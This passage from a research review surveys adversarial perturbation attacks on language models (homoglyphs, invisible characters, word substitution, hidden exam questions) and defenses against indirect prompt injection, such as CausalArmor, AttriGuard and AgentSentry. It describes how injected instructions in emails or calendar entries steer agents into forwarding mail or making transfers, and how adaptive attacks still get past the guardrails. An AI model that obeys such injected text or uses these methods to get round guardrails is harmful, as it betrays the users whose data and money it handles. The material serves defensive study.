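The accuracies on GSM8K before the attack are implausibly low. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 17.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured 82.8% for a model of the same name and size. The models that Zhang and colleagues attacked may have had trouble with the prompt or the answer format, so some of their few correct answers may have been easy to change.

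The number of questions is also in doubt. Zhang and colleagues say that they used 300, but they report a figure of 47.5%, which would be 142.5 questions. Every GSM8K accuracy in their main results is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 questions. If they used 40, GPT-4 Turbo answered 11 correctly before the attack and one afterwards, so the 91% success rate is based on 11 questions.

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Zhang, Li and colleagues), doesn't settle this. It renames the method Adaptive Greedy Local Search and applies it to systems that rewrite a user's prompt before answering. It reports the same accuracies as the first paper, but lists 1,000 questions per dataset. It also attributes to Llama 3.1 70B the results that the first paper gives for a 13B version.

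Both papers report that the method beats older attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, on GPT-3.5. In the first paper, the older attacks' success rates come from PromptBench, a separate benchmark, so the conditions may have differed. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, the new method's reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are identical (88.00% before the attack and 33.33% afterwards), so the comparison may be between attacks on two different models.

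Replacing a verb in a math problem, for example changing "bought" to "sold", can also change the correct answer. A model that correctly solves the new problem would then count as fooled.

RL-ATTACK, which trains a model to suggest substitutions, has also had some success against models that write their answers. Chen and colleagues report that it beat a strong optimization-based attack in four of six settings.

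### Assignments that students can read but models can't solve

Teachers can use the same techniques to discourage cheating, by altering an assignment so that students can still understand it but a chatbot given a pasted copy gets it wrong.

Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, to find the most influential tokens. They calculated the values on CodeRL, an open code-writing model, as a surrogate for the commercial models that students use. Then they changed the top tokens by removing letters, swapping in look-alike letters, substituting synonyms or deleting the tokens. They also used the values to choose whole sentences to rephrase or remove.

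One study tested assignments from two programming courses at the University of Arizona. All five models failed every problem from the first course, so the study altered only problems that some model could at least partly solve. Replacing letters in the top five tokens with look-alikes lowered GPT-3.5's score on 34% of these problems and GitHub Copilot's on 11%. Replacing a top token with a synonym lowered their scores on 43% and 39%, respectively. Removing sentences lowered them on 89% and 80%, but a student might also need the missing sentence.

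Choosing the best technique for each problem lowered the models' scores on more than 90% of the problems. A teacher could identify that technique only by first testing every version of the problem on the model. Salim and colleagues also didn't compare SHAP's choices with randomly chosen tokens, so the results don't show whether SHAP's ranking helped.

They then asked 30 students who had already taken the courses to solve assignments with ChatGPT. They discarded the results of one student who used GPT-4, so the remaining results are all for GPT-3.5. Together, the alterations lowered the average correctness score by 77%. However, the experiment used only assignments for which at least one alteration had already worked well on GPT-3.5, so the drop may be smaller for a typical assignment.

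Look-alike letters alone now seem to be a weak defense. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a textbook question after look-alikes had replaced nearly all its characters, which made it hard for people to read. The models could also fill in missing words. When the researchers deleted "rational" from "a nonzero rational number" in a well-known proof question, the models restored it and answered the original question.

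Alexander and colleagues therefore changed the questions before substituting characters. In the same proof question, they replaced *x* with 7*x*, which hardly changes the proof, and then replaced the 7 with a look-alike character. ChatGPT ignored the unfamiliar character and proved the textbook version. A model that can't read the look-alike as a 7 can't recover the coefficient from the rest of the question.

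Altering more of a question sometimes made the attack less effective. In a question about a sum of fractions, the researchers replaced every numerator with the same character that looks like a 7. ChatGPT treated it as the constant π, factored it out and solved the rest of the problem. When they replaced only one numerator, ChatGPT read it as a 1 and solved the wrong problem.

They report fooling both chatbots on all 69 questions they tested, with an average of fewer than two attempts and about three altered characters per question. They chose the characters by hand, through trial and error, without calculating influence scores. The lowest number of altered characters was zero, which suggests that a model sometimes got a question wrong without any look-alike characters. They don't report how the chatbots did on the reworded questions alone, so it's unclear how many errors came from the altered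 characters.

Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also claim in *DoPE* that better training and preprocessing have made edits to individual tokens "largely ineffective in real assessment settings", although they don't test this. Their method instead hides a different version of each question in the exam file, so a student sees the original while a chatbot that processes the file may receive the hidden version.

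In tests on GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this attack prevented a successful answer or produced the intended wrong answer in 96.3% of attempts. That figure includes refusals. A model that answers the hidden question correctly has read its input correctly, so the result is not evidence that the models are sensitive to small changes.

### How much character noise can a model handle?

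Zhuo and colleagues tested a much heavier alteration, also intended for online exams. They inserted invisible characters after every visible character in a problem, so their method doesn't need to find influential tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with one or three invisible characters after each visible one. Models in "thinking" mode write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Unaltered | One inserted | Three inserted |
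|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on clean text, but one inserted character lowered it by 6 points for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 84 points for Llama. Accuracy on clean text is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model handles altered characters.

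The insertions break words into single characters and add meaningless tokens between them. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues tested models on clean problems with every character as its own token. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3%, and Qwen3 32B scored 93.0%, compared with 95.6% under normal tokenization, so most of Llama's loss must come from the extra tokens. Misspelling attacks partly rely on splitting words this way, which large models seem to handle well.

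Models also did better when the prompt included one example of how to restore the clean text before solving the problem. Llama's accuracy with one inserted character rose from 10.0% to 50.8%, and Qwen3 30B's, with thinking turned off, rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. Much of the original failure therefore did not come from a fixed limit on what the models could read.

Inserting one character did more harm in longer texts. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction barely changed Qwen3 30B's accuracy on clean problems, but on problems with one inserted character, it lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3% in thinking mode and from 43.4% to 5.2% without thinking.

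Wen and colleagues tested whether GPT models could read altered code by showing each model a piece of JavaScript and a description and asking whether the two matched. The correct answer was always "Yes". They used the four kinds of hidden change from *Bad Characters* and altered the code from the beginning onward, without ranking its tokens.

The accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 fell gradually as the level of alteration increased. Between the lowest and highest levels, it dropped from 86.7% to 67.7% with look-alikes and from 60.3% to 15.3% with hidden deletions. GPT-4o answered every unaltered sample correctly, but its accuracy on altered samples was at most 2.3% at any level.

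Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o answered "No" because it detected the unusual characters. That answer may be reasonable, because code with look-alike letters in its keywords wouldn't run. The experiment had no mismatched pairs, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o noticed the tampering or couldn't read the code.

### Which models does the evidence cover?

The studies differ both in the models they tested and in how they chose what to change.

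| Task | Study | How it chose what to change | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Wang and colleagues | Word frequencies in the documents | GTR |
| Search ranking | Karmakar and colleagues | Fixed rules, or gradients | BERT, monoT5 |
| Tool choice | Chen and colleagues | Removal effects on the target | GPT-4o, Phi-4 |
| Question answering | Zhang and colleagues | Parts of speech | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 |
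| Programming assignments | Salim and colleagues | Shapley values on a surrogate | GPT-3.5, Mistral, Copilot |
| Theory problems | Alexander and colleagues | By hand | ChatGPT and Gemini, versions not named |
| Exam files | Shekhar and colleagues | Replacement of whole questions | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Invisible characters | Zhuo and colleagues | Every character | Qwen3, DeepSeek |
| Reading code | Wen and colleagues | From the start of the code | GPT-4o |

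SEEM is the only attack in the table that finds influential words through black-box measurements on the target itself. The newest closed model in that study is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the attack had only a modest effect on it. The newest models named in any of these studies date from 2025, and the attack used on them swaps whole questions. None of the studies reports a success rate for leave-one-out against a named language model released in 2026.

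The closest evidence on newer models comes from images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports black-box attacks on models that process both images and text. The success rates depend heavily on the score a response needs to count as a success. With the loosest threshold, the attack succeeded on 97% of attempts against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the strictest, the rates were 28%, 29% and 7%. These rates don't show how often an attack that has to replace words would succeed.

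## Can the same measurements protect a model?

A defender who runs a language model can also remove parts of its input and see what changes. The defender has access to all the model's scores and doesn't have to ration queries, though each query still takes computing time.

### Detecting altered words

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) describes a detector of adversarial examples that uses leave-one-out. It replaces each word of an incoming text with an unknown-word token and compares the logits of the possible labels. If the model gives the full text the label y*, the score of word i is

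WDR(xᵢ) = f_y*(x∖xᵢ) − max f_y(x∖xᵢ),

where f_y is the logit of label y, x∖xᵢ is the text with word i replaced, and the maximum runs over every label except y*. WDR stands for "Word-level Differential Reaction". A positive score means that the label survives without the word, and a negative score means that it changes.

Most attacks alter as few words as possible, so removing an altered word often restores the original label. The label of an unaltered text is usually more stable. In the paper's example, a review keeps its label even without its most important word, "worst". The detector uses the words' scores to classify the text as adversarial or not.

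Measuring the effect of removing each word doesn't always reveal which one was altered. If the attacker has changed only one word, removing the new word leaves the same text as removing the old one, so the original label comes back only if the old word wasn't necessary for it. In the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the probability of "positive" was 0.88 with "superb", 0.46 with "terrific" in its place, and 0.41 with neither. Removing "terrific" from the altered review leaves the label negative, so the score for the altered word isn't suspicious, while the score for the genuine word "superb" is, because removing it from the original review changes the label.

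This should be uncommon, because deleting a single word rarely changes a label. But attackers start with the words whose removal matters most, and those are also the most likely to be necessary. The other words' scores can still help the detector, because many attacks stop as soon as the label changes. The text is then close to the boundary between two labels, where removing almost any word that supports the new label may change the label back.

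Checking a 215-word review this way takes 216 runs of the classifier instead of one. An attacker who knows about the detector and can see the model's scores can calculate the same numbers before submitting a text.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers. If a message contains an instruction, the agent may follow it as though the user had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it also works through web pages, shared documents and anything else an agent reads. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private information by email without the user clicking on anything.

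These attacks are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person would usually recognize the injected text as an instruction. But leave-one-out suits the defender, who wants to know whether an action depends on the user's request or on the injected text before letting the agent take it, for example before it sends money or forwards a file.

Three guardrails published in 2026 are designed to measure this. All three were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. The current version has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases with an injected instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task.

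### CausalArmor: removing the request and the tool results

CausalArmor (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks only privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing something. The agent can search or read without a check.

For a privileged action Y, the guardrail measures how strongly each part of the context C supports it. It removes the user's request and calculates how much less likely the action becomes. It then puts the request back and does the same with each untrusted span, where a span is one tool result, such as an email. The effect of part X is

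Δ_X = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|.

Dividing by |Y|, the number of tokens in the proposed action, makes long and short actions comparable.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and email a summary to a flatmate. Someone has hidden an instruction in the notice to make a bank transfer. The table shows invented log probabilities for two actions the agent might propose, the requested email and the bank transfer, each 20 tokens long.

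| Context | Requested email | Hidden transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4 | −4 |
| Without the user's request | −44 | −6 |
| Without the notice | −24 | −64 |
| Effect of the request | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Effect of the notice | 1.0 | 3.0 |

CausalArmor flags a span if its effect exceeds the effect of the user's request minus a margin τ. With the default of τ = 0, it allows the email and flags the notice when the agent proposes the transfer. With a larger τ, it flags more spans.

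When the guardrail flags a span, a second language model rewrites it, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the request. The guardrail also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the span, since that reasoning may already include the hidden instruction as part of the job. The agent then chooses its action again and continues the task. Without the blanking step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

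Closed models often don't return the probabilities this test needs, and repeated calls to them are expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the effects on a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B. The guardrail then measures what would influence Gemma, which may differ from what influenced the agent. In their tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the guardrail blocked nearly all the attacks when the substitute model had more than 12 billion parameters, but missed more when it was smaller.

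They also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds in a task of T steps:

P(success) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ)).

M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the untrusted text is absent, and γ is the further advantage the right action gains from cleaning the text. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that β and γ are both positive, so it assumes that the cleaning has worked and doesn't show that the test will find the right span.

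Leave-one-out can miss redundant spans, just as it misses redundant words. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread influence across several spans, but argue that this is hard in practice because some piece of text usually has to contain the decisive instruction. They suggest testing groups of spans as future work.

In a harder benchmark called DoomArena, the attacker rewrites product information to fit the conversation it has read. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defense and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapts to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's test, which would be harder.

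### AttriGuard: weakening the text instead of removing it

Removing a whole email also removes its facts. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the agent can't make the payment without the invoice, even if the invoice is legitimate. AttriGuard therefore replaces outside text with a weaker version that should keep the facts but have less power to direct the agent.

A language model rewrites the text, turning data structures and code-like text into ordinary sentences. It also turns direct address into reports, so an instruction to "you" becomes a statement about what the text recommends. A stronger setting also tones down claims that an action is necessary.

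The agent then chooses its next action again from the weakened text. AttriGuard uses the same record of the agent's earlier actions in both runs, because otherwise small differences in planning could build up and be mistaken for the effect of the text. If the second run proposes the same tool with the same details, AttriGuard allows the action. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a separate model judges whether the action still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't propose the tool, AttriGuard blocks the action and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

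In the terms used for single words, CausalArmor measures a removal effect and AttriGuard approximates a substitution effect. AttriGuard needs no probabilities, so it works on models that return only text, but it checks only whether the model repeats the action in one re-run.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on four models against four fixed attacks, and it reduced the attacks' success rate on AgentDojo to essentially zero. They also let an automated attacker with information about how the defense worked make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Against MELON, an earlier defense that also re-runs the agent, the rate with Gemini was 82.0%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts gave the attacker no further successes against AttriGuard.

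But these tests used the stronger rewriting, while the main tests of ordinary tasks used the milder setting, so a single configuration may not achieve both sets of results. He and colleagues also excluded 62 of 944 attack cases, including those where the user had explicitly told the agent to do whatever an outside document said.

All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a website. An agent might reasonably do that while gathering information for the user, so it still did so in the re-run without any forceful instruction. AttriGuard works least well when a harmful action looks like a sensible step in the task.

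### AgentSentry: comparing re-runs over time

An injected instruction may stay in the context without effect for several steps, until the agent has a chance to act on it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the measurement each time a tool returns something and tracks how the measurements change.

AgentSentry compares up to four runs, none of which carries out any action:

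| | Tool result as received | Tool result after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Fixed test question | Run 3 | Run 4 |

The test question replaces the user's request and asks whether the tool result instructs the agent to do anything, and if so, what. Cleaning then removes the passages identified with this question.

The score S_L is the share of re-runs with the original tool result that reproduce the agent's proposed action, minus the share of re-runs with the cleaned result that do. S_M is the same difference for the action that the test question produced. In the published settings, each share is 0 or 1 because the system normally runs each version once. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive.

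It can also raise an alarm based on a trend. It fits a straight line to the last three values of S_M, and another to the last three values of a score that measures how much the proposed action depends on the user's request. The risk is the average of the first line's rise per step and the second line's fall per step. If S_M goes 0, 0, 1 and the user-request score stays level, the first line rises by 0.5 per step and the risk is 0.25, which is exactly the alarm threshold. A third rule looks for proposed actions that match an instruction found earlier.

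In one test, a calendar entry contained a hidden instruction to read and forward the user's email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact, then creating a lunch event. It still proposed both actions when the calendar entry was cleaned, so AgentSentry allowed them, although the test question had already exposed the hidden instruction. The agent next proposed reading unread email, but it did not propose this with the cleaned entry. AgentSentry blocked that action, and the agent finished arranging the lunch.

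On 560 attacks in the office suite, agents completed 92.3% of the users' tasks with the full AgentSentry system, which continues from the cleaned text, and 55.4% when it stopped at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

### What the developers and their rivals found

The developers' own results on AgentDojo look similar for all three guardrails. Each attack figure below is an average over the attacks tested in that paper, and the papers used different sets of attacks. Time is relative to the same agent with no defense. AttriGuard's times come from runs under attack, while the others come from ordinary tasks.

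| Guardrail and model | Attacks, no defense | Attacks, defended | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, defended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.2× |
| CausalArmor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 0.2% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.3× |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 67.4% | 2.8× |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 2.9× |
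| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 2.2× |

In most rows, the defense lowers ordinary performance by five to seven percentage points. Gemini's improvement with AttriGuard is odd, since blocking actions shouldn't help with harmless tasks. AttriGuard's extra instruction to the agent about grouping its tool calls may have helped.

Zhang and colleagues ran all three guardrails on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-Max and got much less favorable results for the two rivals. The table gives the range across the three models. A false alarm is any intervention in an ordinary task.

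| Guardrail | Attack success | False alarms | User's task completed despite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 0% | 40–58% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 45–66% | 48–56% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 21–26% | 68–75% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% | 72–82% |

Zhang and colleagues know their own system best and had a reason to want it to outperform its rivals. They also used different models and attacks from those in the rivals' papers. None of the 949 attacks on AgentSentry succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 0.39%.

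*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for CausalArmor's high rate of false alarms. The team rebuilt CausalArmor's test from the published description because they had no released code. Their version intervened in 18 of 26 harmless privileged actions. It let 3.4% of 949 attacks succeed, a success rate higher than Kim and colleagues reported but far lower than Zhang and colleagues reported. A false alarm causes an unnecessary rewrite, so the agent may still complete the task.

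All three defenses did worse when the attack took place over a longer task. In 96 such cases, 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks of the same kind. When Zhang and colleagues designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry, 2 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent still succeeded. Both attacks supplied a false but plausible fact, which a search for hidden instructions isn't designed to catch.

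### Influence is not permission

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so the transfer depends heavily on what the banking tool returns. By the logic of CausalArmor's test, this looks like an attack, even though the user asked for the payment.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of cases to isolate the problem. The two cases in each pair have the same action, purpose and user permission, and differ only in whether one necessary detail, such as the account number, comes from the user or from a legitimate tool. They used a Llama model and a Gemma model to calculate CausalArmor's margin, which is the user's influence minus the influence of untrusted text.

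Moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs on both models. The margin fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. At CausalArmor's default threshold, this changed at least one "allow" to a "flag" in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

In another version of the experiment, the money went to someone the user never named. These unauthorized actions looked more suspicious than the authorized ones that relied on a tool, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the test picks up something about real attacks. But on average, the margin moved further when a harmless detail came from a different source than when the action became unauthorized.

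No threshold separated authorized from unauthorized actions well. When Ahad and colleagues chose one that flagged no authorized actions, the test caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

The cases are artificial, and the researchers supplied the unauthorized actions instead of waiting for a model to choose them, so the results don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. The problem also occurs in ordinary AgentDojo tasks. In those tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of privileged actions when the user had supplied the necessary detail, and in 17% when the agent had to look it up. This comparison covers fewer than 29 actions.

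In 240 runs of each kind, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, although it should do better because its weakened text still contains the account number. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 36 points in one direction to 15 in the other. The final check blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorized actions never reached that check, because the re-run proposed the same action and AttriGuard let them through.

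The effect of a defense also depends on what the agent does after a block. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks. They expected it to disrupt more of what the user wanted when conflicting outside text was present, but their main test pointed the other way. In runs with such text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 without the defense and 2 of 70 with it. The authorized outcome occurred in 38 runs without the defense and 47 with it, though this improvement could be due to chance. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent usually went back and did what the user had asked. When AttriGuard blocked an authorized action, which happened in nine cases, the user never got the result.

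He and colleagues had already named heavy delegation as a limit of their approach. They argue that the attribution is still correct in such cases. The user has handed a decision to outside text, and a causal test can't tell whether that text is genuine. In CausalArmor, by Kim and colleagues, a flag leads to cleaning instead of refusal, so the payment to Alice can still go through if the cleaning leaves the account number in place. In the version that Ahad and colleagues rebuilt, the cleaning added about 2.4 seconds to each flagged action.

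Even so, influence doesn't show whether the user permitted an action, so a guardrail also has to compare the action with what the user allowed, for example by checking that the recipient is still Alice. AgentSentry does some of this after an alarm by checking that the user's request, the trusted records or the cleaned text supports each sensitive detail of an action. A false account number could still pass this check if it remains in the cleaned text.

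### Smoothing with a certificate

A developer can also make a model less sensitive to small changes by training it on adversarial examples, as Li and colleagues did with their detector of machine-written text, but this gives no guarantee against new examples. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presents CISS, a method that does give a guarantee for one kind of attack.

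CISS turns a text into a vector, makes many copies of it, and adds different random noise to each. A classifier labels every copy, and CISS returns the most common label. Changing a word moves the original vector, but if the move is small compared with the noise, that label should stay the same.

Proving this for a particular text takes two numbers. The first is the furthest that any allowed combination of synonyms could move the vector. CISS calculates it by following the highest and lowest possible values through a small network. The second is the distance the vector can move before the winning label might lose:

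R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, R is 2.33. If the synonyms can't move the vector further than R, none of them can change the label, so the order in which an attacker tries them doesn't matter.

Estimating p takes many noisy copies of the text. Even if 300 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.977, which gives an R of 2.0. With 30,000 copies, R can reach 3.5. Zhao and colleagues used 30,050 copies per text.

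CISS gave the right label with a certificate for 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 83.8% and 69.2% for the best earlier methods. An actual synonym attack on IMDB reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy to 5.7%, while CISS kept 78.3%, which is consistent with its certified minimum of 76.5%.

The guarantee holds however many words an attacker replaces, but only if every replacement is a synonym from a fixed table. It doesn't cover misspellings, hidden characters or other synonyms. CISS did fairly well against attacks that also rearranged or edited sentences, with accuracies between 74% and 83%, but the guarantee doesn't cover those changes.

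Zhao and colleagues explain the method in causal terms. Professional critics might use more jargon and also write harsher reviews, so a classifier could learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review. Jargon is then a confounder, and averaging over random noise is supposed to remove its influence:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn,

where n stands for style and other features an attacker can manipulate. This assumes that random noise in the vector behaves like real variation in style, which is hard to check. The certificate doesn't depend on that assumption, because it follows from the size of the noise and the result of the vote.

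Smoothing also makes an attacker's measurements less useful. If the model returns a result based on a few noisy copies, the noise hides the small effects of removing a word, and the attacker has to repeat queries to detect them. Large effects will still show, and the certificate doesn't cover deletions, so an attacker could still learn which words matter. But the attacker couldn't change the label of a certified text by swapping in synonyms from the table.

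### Normalizing characters

Hidden changes to characters are simpler to fix. Before the text reaches the model, a program can remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters with standard ones, and convert reordered or deleted text to the form a reader sees. This takes almost no computing time and doesn't require retraining.

A program could strip out the invisible characters that Zhuo and colleagues inserted into math problems. This would recover the original problems exactly, so the loss of accuracy should disappear.

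It is hard to decide which characters are suspicious. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, and documents that mix Arabic or Hebrew with English may need characters that control reading direction. A Cyrillic letter is probably a trick inside an English word but normal in a Russian name. Rules that are too broad damage legitimate text in languages that models often handle less well.

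Normalization also does not change the attacker's measurements. Deleting "superb" still has the same effect, and the attacker can still replace the word with a synonym or an ordinary misspelling.

### Limiting queries and scores

Leave-one-out queries are conspicuous because they are nearly identical. For a 215-word review, any two of the shortened versions share at least 213 words. A provider could store each user's recent queries, compare them, and slow down or block the user after, say, 100 near-copies, before the ranking is complete.

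Methods that need fewer queries, such as BinarySelect's search for the top word or the hard-label attack by Guo and colleagues, would still fit within such a query limit. An attacker with a good surrogate model can run the whole search on it and send the target only the finished text. Query limits therefore work best against attackers who have to measure effects on the target itself.

The provider has to store users' texts for long enough to compare them, which raises privacy concerns. Many honest users also send near-copies when they revise a draft, test a prompt, or submit the same form with different names. Researchers would lose access too, since audits like the one by Rauba and colleagues need thousands of answers to almost identical prompts.

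Providers can also return less precise scores. Rounding to one decimal place would hide the effects of most words in the invented film review. But removing "superb" would still lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, removing "but" would lower it to 0.7, and removing "acting" to 0.8, so the attacker would get the same top three words in the same order. Returning only the label would hide more, but hard-label attacks would still work, and legitimate users would lose the confidence scores.
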